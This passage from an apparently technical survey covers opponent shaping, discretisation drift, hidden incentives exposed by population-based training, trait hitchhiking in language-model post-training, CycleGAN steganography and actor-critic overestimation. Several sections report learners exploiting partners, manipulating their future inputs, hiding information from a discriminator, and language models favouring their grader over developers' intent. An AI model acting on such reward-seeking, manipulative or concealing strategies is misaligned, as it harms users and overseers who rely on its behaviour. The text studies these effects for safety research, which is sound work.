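Newer methods avoid LOLA's second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method by Duque and colleagues. It changes an action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour. For two agents, the modified advantage is

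own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an agent's past advantages add up to 2. An action that costs the agent 0.5 but benefits the other by 1 then has a modified advantage of −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. Training will reinforce it, so the agent learns to reward the other when things have gone well for itself. The formula fits into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, excluded the method from their comparison because it failed their reproduction tests.

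### Unrolled adversarial networks

Generators can look ahead in a similar way. Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier method by Metz and colleagues, called *unrolling*, that takes the generator's gradient through several future updates of the discriminator. According to Foerster and colleagues, unrolling makes adversarial training more stable. It requires an end-to-end differentiable loss, which reinforcement learning usually lacks.

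The circling example with losses xy and −xy suggests why. The generator controls x, and the discriminator controls y, which it increases by ηx at each step. If the generator's loss is computed K discriminator steps ahead with x held fixed, y becomes y + Kηx. The loss is then xy + Kηx², and its slope in x is y + 2Kηx. The extra 2Kηx moves x towards 0. With five steps of size 0.1, the slope is y + x, and the pair spirals into the equilibrium instead of away from it.

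Unrolling also changes the outcome for the leader and follower. If the follower takes steps of size 0.1, unrolling three steps captures 27% of its eventual response, and the leader's total gradient is still negative. Unrolling four steps captures 34%, which is just enough to make the gradient positive, so θ rises to 1.

### What finite steps add

Ordinary updates also create interactions that don't appear in the losses. During each step, a part follows the slope calculated at the start, even though the slope changes as both parts move. With infinitely small steps, it would follow the slope as it changed. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between the two paths *discretisation drift*.

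Suppose x moves at rate f, y moves at rate g, and both parts take steps of size h at the same time. Rosca and colleagues prove that these steps closely follow the continuous path

dx/dt = f − (h/2) × (f × ∂f/∂x + g × ∂f/∂y)

with a matching equation for y. The first term in the brackets is the *self term*, which comes from the part's own movement. The second is the *interaction term*, which comes from the other part's movement. The approximation is good only for small steps, because its error after one step is proportional to h³.

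In a zero-sum game, the drift makes each part behave as if its loss also included h/4 times its own squared slope, minus h/4 times the other part's squared slope. This pushes each part to make its own slope flatter and the other part's steeper.

In the circling example, the first part's modified loss is xy + (h/4)y² − (h/4)x². The last term pushes x away from 0, which makes the other part's slope steeper. The same happens to y, so the pair spirals outwards. The modified losses predict that the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + h² per step, which matches the exact calculation.

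The drift is different if the parts take turns, because the second part responds to the first part's new position. If the first part's step size is more than half the second's, this reverses the sign of the second part's interaction term, which then pushes the second part to flatten the first part's slope. In the circling example with equal step sizes, one part now pushes outwards and the other inwards. These effects cancel over a lap, so the pair stays close to its circle.

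Rosca and colleagues tested these predictions on generative adversarial networks trained on small images with plain gradient descent. In the alternating runs, they updated the discriminator first. Simultaneous updates worked much worse than alternating ones. Alternating updates worked best when the discriminator's learning rate was more than half the generator's, as the theory suggests. They then added terms to the losses to cancel the interaction terms in simultaneous training. This matched the best image quality they got with Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser, although training took longer and results varied more between runs. The order of updates made little difference with the generator loss that makes the game non-zero-sum.

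The drift differs from steering. In a zero-sum game, looking one step ahead adds a steering term to a part's loss, which is a positive multiple of the other part's squared slope, while simultaneous drift subtracts such a multiple. The drift therefore pushes each part in the opposite direction to the steering term, whether or not this benefits the part.

### When drift has a loss function

The interaction term for x depends on the product of ∂²L₁/∂x∂y and ∂L₂/∂y. If the two losses are identical or exact opposites, this product is, up to its sign, half the derivative of (∂L₁/∂y)² with respect to x, so it can be written as part of the gradient of a modified loss. This is generally impossible for other pairs of losses.

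For example, suppose the first part controls two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has the loss x₁y. The second part controls y and has the loss −x₂y, so y moves at rate x₂. The drift adds (h/2)x₂ to the rate at which x₁ moves and nothing to the rate at which x₂ moves. No loss function produces this drift, because the cross effects between x₁ and x₂ are unequal (h/2 and 0).

*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) avoids the problem by treating the other part's last update as a constant. In the example, this replaces x₂ in the drift with its value at the start of the step, and the drift then follows from adding −(h/2) × (old x₂) × x₁ to the first part's loss. But each step needs a new modified loss, so a developer cannot use one as a fixed objective to predict where training will end.

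### Relative speed and feedback

If one part learns much more slowly than another, the fast part has almost settled by the time the slow one changes. The fast part can therefore treat the slow part as fixed and be nearly correct. The same assumption would be wrong for the slow part, because the fast part reacts whenever the slow part changes. This puts the slow part in the position of a leader, but it won't necessarily behave like one.

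Suppose the follower in the constructed example settles completely after each of the leader's steps. The leader's ordinary gradient is still −0.25θ, because it holds φ constant at its settled value. With a step size of 0.01, θ falls from 0.4 to about 0.03 in 1,000 steps. A smaller step size would only slow its fall.

The result can be different if the leader learns by trial and error. Suppose θ is 0.4, φ is 0.3 and the leader's utility is 0.04. The leader then tries raising θ to 0.5. If it scores the change before the follower reacts, its utility falls to 0.025 and it rejects the change. If it waits until φ has risen to 0.375, its utility is 0.0625 and it keeps the change. In the second case, the leader behaves as if it had a steering term, although it has never calculated the follower's response.

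The follower's speed determines how much of its response the score includes. If the follower takes steps of size 0.1, the leader must wait five steps before the change looks worthwhile, compared with one step if the size is 0.5.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this kind of feedback to train a small, two-billion-parameter language model in repeated games against a second copy of itself. The second copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode to increase its reward in that episode. The first, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all five, so its feedback included the effects of its actions on what the other copy learned. The table gives the average reward per round after training.

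| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary learners usually settled on hares, but the shaper led its partner to hunt stags. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. The partner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so this result is not an equilibrium, and an analysis that assumed best responses would have ruled it out.

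The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone could explain the results by giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, and found that it could not. This suggests that feedback matters, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of slower updates from that of scoring over a longer period. The experiments also used only one small model and simple games with two actions per player.

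Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a changing policy can steer another learner. They trained a neural network as the update rule for a game-playing agent, with the agent's average return over a lifetime of 100 matches as the objective. The opponent was often learning during those matches too, but the network's training did not differentiate through the opponent's learning. Once trained, the rule used only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in its own matches.

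They then tested the rule in the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner for 50 matches. At first, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the agent playing its final policy from the start. The ordinary learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the agent's policy had changed over the matches. When two agents with the trained rule played each other, they came to cooperate almost completely.

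The method did not produce steering in Coin Game, a more complex version of the dilemma set on a grid. There, the rule could only rescale an ordinary gradient step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues think this restriction probably prevented steering. Feedback that includes another part's learning may therefore have little effect if the update rule cannot use it.

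### The same diagram under different update rules

The leader-follower example shows how much an incentive analysis can miss if it considers only variables and losses. In every row of this table, the leader has the same utility and the follower the same loss, and θ starts at 0.4 with the follower settled.

| How the leader learns | Final value of θ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, at any speed | 0 |
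| Gradient through one follower step of size 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient through four such steps | 1 |
| Gradient through the full response | 1 |
| Trial and error, scored before the follower reacts | 0 |
| Trial and error, scored after the follower settles | 1 |

All six cases would have the same influence diagram. Adding mechanism nodes would show that the follower's rule responds to the leader's, but not whether the leader's updates account for this response. The best-response assumption of Kenton and colleagues predicts the right outcome in the three cases where θ ends at 0. In the other three, the leader gives up immediate utility to change what the follower learns. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer the follower is present in all six cases but hidden in the three where θ ends at 0.

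A developer therefore needs to know whether any part's gradient passes through another part's update, and whether any part's score includes results from after another part has learned. Both can change while the stated objectives stay the same. For instance, if a program calculates the follower's update inside the leader's loss, a single stop-gradient can determine whether the leader has a steering term. Scoring a part over a longer period, or adding an outer loop that selects learners by their long-run results, can introduce steering without changing how the program computes gradients.

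## Experiments in which an outer selection loop exposes a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether an outer loop can reveal an incentive that stays hidden in ordinary training. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, their term for a change that a learner causes in the distribution of its own future inputs. This shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, but it is a problem if a learner raises its score by making its task easier, like the recommender that drives difficult users away.

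In two very simple "unit tests", a learner can do well either as intended or by changing its future inputs. It fails the test if it uses the second method.

### Population-based training

The main outer loop in these experiments was *population-based training*, a 2017 method that trains many learners in parallel. After every *interval*, a fixed number of ordinary training steps, it does three things:

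1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It randomly changes the settings of all the learners, such as their learning rates.

Krueger and colleagues used the method to tune learning rates. But the second step copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, so the outer loop also selects behaviour directly. Outer loops that choose only settings have less influence over what learners do.

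In both unit tests, a learner's score was its performance on the last step of the interval. The outer loop was not explicitly designed to reward long-term results.

### A wrong guess that makes the next task easier

In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers without any information about them. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly 0.

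Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it guesses just over 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls to 0. The deliberately wrong guess therefore lowers the total error to about 1.25 in the long run.

A wrong guess increases the current error and brings its benefit one step later. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, so it moves the second guess towards 0 and the incentive to guess wrongly stays hidden.

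### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the second test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the learner short-sighted by training it only on the current reward. It should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

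A learner that ignores the future has no reason to change its future inputs, so short-sightedness looks like a simple way to prevent manipulation. The test checks whether this works, so it counts cooperation as failure.

### How the outer loop changed the results

Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests, but learners in large populations under population-based training often failed. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selection steps both raised the failure rate, as Krueger and colleagues had expected. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop then preserves and copies. Shorter intervals let the outer loop do this more often.

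A short calculation shows why the two loops pull in opposite directions. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p in every round. Its average reward is

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = 0.5p − 0.5

The first p is the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round, and −0.5p is the cost of cooperating now. Ordinary training treats the previous choice as fixed, so it responds only to the cost and lowers p. The outer loop compares whole learners, whose previous choices also depended on p, so it favours a higher p. The ordinary gradient and the steering term, here −0.5 and +1, have the same relationship as in the leader-follower example.

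A single-agent test applied to one round would miss the incentive to control the next round, because no path in the diagram runs from the learner's choice through the next round to the current reward. Adding an outer loop does not change the diagram. To reveal the incentive, a developer would have to draw the outer loop as an agent that chooses p, because p affects both the previous choice and the current one.

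Krueger and colleagues note that some researchers model the inner learner as playing a best response to the outer loop, but the outer loop in their own experiments was too powerful for that assumption. The assumption also wrongly predicts that a short-sighted learner will always defect, since defecting is its best response whatever it did before.

The learners' cooperation also appears to be control-seeking in the counterfactual sense. If the previous choice no longer affected reward, cooperating would lower reward by 0.5 per round with no later benefit, and the outer loop would favour defectors.

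### Two mechanisms

One of two explanations Krueger and colleagues propose for the failures is that the outer loop works over a longer period. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends partly on what it did on the ninth, so selection can reward accepting a lower score on one step to get a higher score later.

This cannot explain why population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was one step. The paper's second explanation is that a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to start from a better position.

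The paper illustrates this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The outer loop acts after every round, and there is no ordinary training. The table continues the paper's example until defection disappears.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
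| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1, which changes nothing |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |

Defection spreads to a second learner because the first defector briefly earns the highest reward. But each defector can exploit its own past cooperation only once. After that, it earns less than the cooperators, and the outer loop removes it.

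Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations with algorithms that each had only one of the properties. The first algorithm replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the total reward over a window of recent steps. Learners cooperated only if this window was longer than one step. A longer window is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even if the outer loop doesn't copy learners.

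The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action, and this agent did so by averaging only immediate rewards. It took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and acted at random otherwise. If its previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. But in three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

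This happens because its choices come in streaks. When it defects repeatedly, most of the rewards are −0.5, so the estimate for defecting falls until it is below the estimate for cooperating. It then mostly cooperates and most of the rewards are 0, but an occasional random defection brings 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, another streak of −0.5 rewards lowers it again.

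In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, which fits the observed behaviour. These values imply that about 7% of cooperative choices followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed a cooperative choice. Since the agent must switch in each direction equally often, it would have to cooperate about 86% of the time.

In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the original five, the Q-learning agent failed the test only ten times. These failures depended on giving the agent an artificial memory of being punished for defecting and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, it always learned to defect. When failures did occur, they persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures would arise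 by chance.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy after every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then helps whichever learner replaces it. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts.

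In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose one learner cooperates and four defect. Without swapping, the cooperator gets 0 per round and the defectors get −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always moves to an environment that a defector has just left, so it gets −1, while the defector that follows it gets 0.5. The outer loop therefore replaces the cooperator with a copy of that defector.

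Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method leaves the losses and the stated objective unchanged. It works by separating a learner from the results of its own actions, as long as the copies do not affect one another. Its success is therefore further evidence that the learners had cooperated because they later benefited from doing so.

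### A simulated recommender

To test the effect in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, a recommender predicts which article they will click on, and the site puts its chosen article at the top. The simulation then changes the users in two ways:

- Users of that type become more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much the top article interests them.
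- They become more interested in articles like the top one, and relatively less interested in others.

These changes occur under any recommender, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop makes them larger or faster. Each of the 20 trials had 20 small neural networks that learned from users' clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the networks that predicted clicks most accurately. It didn't tune any settings, so better learning rates cannot explain its effect.

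With the outer loop, recommenders became more accurate sooner. The mix of users changed faster, and their interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left.

A more accurate recommender might change its users faster even without an incentive to, because it shows them more interesting articles, which make them more loyal. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed users more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they changed users less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly capable learners can take advantage of the incentive. If so, a safety test on a weak recommender could miss a problem that appears when its predictions improve.

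This comparison is weaker evidence than the unit tests. Accuracy partly results from the changes in users, since a site with one type of user is easier to predict than a site with ten. Matching recommenders on accuracy therefore doesn't fully separate skill from influence. A more direct test would make users stop responding to recommendations, retrain the learners, and check whether the outer loop still favoured the same articles.

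The results were similar across simulation settings only if the site began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than users' interests did. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in this simulation. The 20 copies of the site began with the same users but drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made it harder for recommenders to learn. The remedy depends on the copies being similar enough for one learner to work well in all of them, which is hard to ensure when each copy changes in response to its learners.

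### The Price equation

Researchers in 2026 began to measure this kind of selection in language-model training with a formula from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is how much of the trait a member of the population has, and T is the population average of s. The weight ω is the member's share of the next generation divided by its share of the current one. The first term, *selection*, is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, *transmission*, accounts for changes in the trait between a member and its copies.

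The equation can separate the two loops in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of five learners always cooperate and three always defect, so T is 0.4. The outer loop copies a cooperator over a defector. The copied cooperator has a weight of 2, the overwritten defector has 0, and the others have 1. The selection term is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2

Suppose ordinary training then lowers each cooperator's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.9. The transmission term is 3 × (−0.1) / 5 = −0.06. The average therefore rises by 0.14, from 0.4 to 0.54, even though ordinary training makes every cooperator less cooperative. With context swapping, the best score goes to a defector that follows a cooperator, and the worst to a cooperator that follows a defector. The selection term becomes −0.2, so both loops reduce cooperation.

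*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to a single language model. The population is the model's possible answers, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer keeps its properties when the model changes, so the transmission term is zero for traits of answers.

For example, suppose half a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are long. In total, 60% are long. If a training step makes every correct answer 20% more likely and every wrong one 20% less likely, the share of long answers rises to

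0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64

The reward may depend only on correctness, but length spreads with it. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to the long tails of male widowbirds, which they describe as associated with reproductive success without making the birds fitter.

### Traits that spread with reward

In their simplest experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave each of 8,192 prompt-answer pairs a hidden quality and a trait. Only quality affected the reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. It could not spread if no answer had it to begin with.

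They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training. Afterwards, they measured how much the model's answers followed wrong hints.

| Hints that were right during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
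|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A model trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when tested without them, so it could learn the arithmetic. With good hints, some runs learned to copy the hint instead. The example question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Copying hints that are right 75% of the time is a much easier way to improve at the start of training.

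This result differs from the case of the widowbird's tail. Following the hint during training caused the model to get higher rewards, whereas in the simpler experiment the trait only accompanied the quality that raised rewards. The Price equation treats both cases alike because covariance does not show causation, so the equation cannot replace the counterfactual test for control-seeking.

A third experiment followed 15 internal features of another model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features associated with reward at the start generally became stronger, but mostly levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps. The changes Soubki and colleagues measured had a correlation of 0.98 with those the equation gave. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers above the one containing these features. They acknowledge that this may be impractical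 in realistic training.

The close match is less impressive than a successful forecast would be, because the equation holds by definition once ω is calculated from the model's probabilities before and after the training step. The experiments mainly show that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions.

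### Forecasting which traits will spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents a method for predicting how a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how much the reward favours it. When applied to reward itself, the method predicts faster improvement if a prompt's sampled answers vary more in reward. After the developers fitted one constant on a single run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Unintended traits are harder to predict than gains in a targeted reward, because their connection to reward may be unknown.

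*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives causation a larger role. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, though how likely the pattern was to begin with also matters. Unlike the long answers in the earlier example, cooperation under population-based training fits this description, because a learner's past cooperation raises its score.

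Seeking reward for its own sake could cause its own selection in many environments. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict that this trait becomes more likely to dominate as training tasks become more varied. Enough variety can compensate for reward-seeking being rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and also predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

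The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

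### Selection when the selector also learns

These studies explain how training can favour traits that nobody chose to reward, but they leave open what happens in systems with several learned parts. In the language-model experiments by Soubki and colleagues, only the policy learned. The reward came from a fixed check of whether the answer was correct, and the training algorithm compared answers with one another instead of using a critic. The policy therefore could not gain by changing how its future answers would be scored.

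Suppose that in iterative RLHF, a certain style of answer causes the next reward model to overrate that style. The style will then spread, and the selection term in the Price equation will be positive at each step. But the term would look the same if the reward model had always overrated the style. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could compare ordinary training with a run in which the reward model learns from a different policy's answers. This would be a form of context swapping, since the policy would no longer benefit from its own influence on the reward model.

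Selection also happens outside training programs, as when a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one, or a platform cuts off agents that break its rules. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which gives these examples, represents all such selection by how often each action brings a reward in each situation. This makes different selection processes easy to compare, but leaves out how an agent's actions might change the customer's standards. The unit tests suggest that this omission matters, because an outer loop can favour behaviour that increases reward only by changing later conditions.

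## Experiments with generators, critics and learned task designers

The recommenders and cooperating learners in the previous experiments changed their behaviour mainly because an outer loop selected among them. Small networks trained only by their ordinary gradients can also look purposeful, and some seem to sabotage their partners or send them secret signals. A simpler explanation often predicts the same behaviour, so the most useful evidence comes from control runs that can show whether the behaviour is purposeful or has the simpler cause.

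### Networks that destabilise each other

In a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates, discretisation drift pushes the generator and the discriminator to make each other's loss steeper. This looks like sabotage, because a steeper loss makes training less stable. Rosca and colleagues measured how much this effect harms training by cancelling it.

Rosca and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and graded the generated images with the Inception Score, which uses a classifier to measure how clear and varied they are. With the push cancelled, the best runs reached about 7.5, level with Adam. These were the top 10% from a search over learning rates and random seeds, so they are a poor guide to a typical run. When the researchers repeated the best setting with 50 seeds, the average was 5.61, with a standard deviation of 2.34. More than half the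 runs scored above 7, but others hardly learned. Limiting the size of the gradients brought another 10% of runs above 7, so very large gradients probably caused some of the failures.

Another comparison by Rosca and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the push is a numerical error rather than sabotage. They kept the original losses but replaced ordinary steps with a Runge-Kutta method, which follows the continuous path much more closely. This also worked better than simultaneous updates, and about as well as cancelling the push. If the losses themselves rewarded each network for destabilising the other, following their gradients more accurately would not remove the problem.

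### Hidden signals between image translators

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. They used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One translator, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two discriminators checked whether the outputs looked like real maps and real photographs. The loss also penalised any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), and likewise for maps.

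The reconstructions were suspiciously good. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. F drew the roof as plain grey, yet G put every dot back in the right place. Chu and colleagues found that F had stored the missing details in faint variations across the map:

- Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could.
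- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Smoother noise, which varied only gradually across the map, had little effect.

They also edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

The losses explain why the translators would form a secret code, without assuming that they agreed on one. A map doesn't show roof patterns or individual trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Suppose half of all grey roofs have dots, and a pixel where a dot can appear is 0 on a dotted roof and 1 on a plain one. If F draws both kinds of roof in the same grey, G's average error on these pixels is at least 0.5. If F makes the dotted roofs one brightness level darker, G can reduce its error to 0. A discriminator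 that does not react to such a small difference adds no penalty.

F and G can reach this point without any agreement. F's gradient passes through G, so F learns which small changes to the map improve the reconstruction, while G learns to respond to those changes. Chu and colleagues showed that a tiny change to almost any map could make G produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training continued, which they interpret as G cooperating. But both translators were reducing the same reconstruction error, and neither needed a steering term because neither had to account for how the other would learn.

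"Concealment" suggests hiding the information from someone. The loss has no term for human viewers, so it is incidental that people cannot see the pattern. It does have a term for the map discriminator, which could more easily reject a map with a conspicuous pattern. If the translators were retrained without that discriminator, the loss would no longer favour a faint pattern. The faintness therefore serves an objective, and F meets the counterfactual definition of control-seeking over the fine detail of its maps. But calling this concealment adds no prediction that we couldn't already make from the joint loss.

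Chu and colleagues suggest a modification that would test this. They would give each map an extra image channel, where F could store the details without altering the visible map. They say this would make hiding unnecessary. If the translators still hid details in the visible channels, that would count against the simple explanation. They left this experiment for future work.

In CycleGAN, F's own objective rewards influence over the map, so this is not a case of parts seeking control over something that no part's objective rewards. If a developer holds G and the discriminators fixed and tests F alone, a path runs from F's map through the reconstruction to F's loss, and the test correctly allows for an incentive to influence the map. The test does not show what form that influence will take, because the diagram represents the whole map as a single node and does not separate its streets from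 its faint patterns.

### Why actors pick overrated actions

Researchers often describe actors as exploiting their critics, although the effect does not require the actor to have a strategy. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), for instance, states that the policy "overexploits" regions where the critic's predictions are too high.

Suppose every available action is worth exactly 10, and the critic's prediction for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The critic is right on average. But the actor picks the action with the highest prediction, which is 11 unless every prediction happens to be too low. With four actions, this happens one time in 16, so the average prediction for the chosen action is

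11 × 15/16 + 9 × 1/16 = 10.875

| Number of equally good actions | Average prediction for the chosen action | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.875 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 10.998 | 0.998 |

The actor has selected among the critic's errors without changing any of them, much as an auction tends to select the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

The overestimate does no harm here, because all the actions are equally good. But suppose one action is worth 10 and the critic predicts this correctly, while the other four are worth 9.5 and the critic's prediction for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one of the four will look better than the best action 15 times out of 16, and the actor will lose 0.5 by choosing it.

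In tasks with many steps, the errors can build up. The critic's training target for an action is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, which is already an overestimate. Suppose every state has four equally good actions, new errors of size 1 arise each time, and later rewards count for 0.9 as much at each step. The average overestimate b then settles where b = 0.9 × (b + 0.875), which gives b = 7.875, almost eight times the size of a single error.

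### Overestimation in trained networks

Researchers had known since the 1990s that this bias affects methods that explicitly take the maximum over a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that it also affects actors that learn by gradient steps. Their proof compares two small updates to the actor, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. The first update produces an actor that is at least as good as the second according to the critic, but no better according to the true values. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second actor on average, its average estimate for the first must be at least as high as the true value.

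They then measured the bias in two simulated robots, one that learned to hop and one that learned to walk. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the actual returns from 1,000 episodes, and found that the critic clearly overestimated the returns for both robots.

An experiment with the hopping robot tested whether the critic's errors came from the critic alone or from its interaction with the actor. The critic's training targets came from a copy of the critic, which was updated to follow the original at an adjustable speed. With a fixed actor, the predictions converged at every speed. Fast updates to the copy made them diverge only when the actor was also learning from the critic's current predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic leads to a poor actor, which makes the critic's predictions worse.

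Their best-known remedy is to train two critics and use the lower of their predictions in the targets. If the actor follows the first critic and the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, the average target in the example with four actions falls from 10.875 to 9.94, slightly below the true value. Real critics' errors are less independent because both critics learn from the same data. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor avoids underrated actions, so those errors tend not to spread.

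The table shows average returns over ten trials for the full method, which also updates the actor less often and smooths the targets, and for a version without the two-critic minimum.

| Simulated robot | Full method | Without the two-critic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

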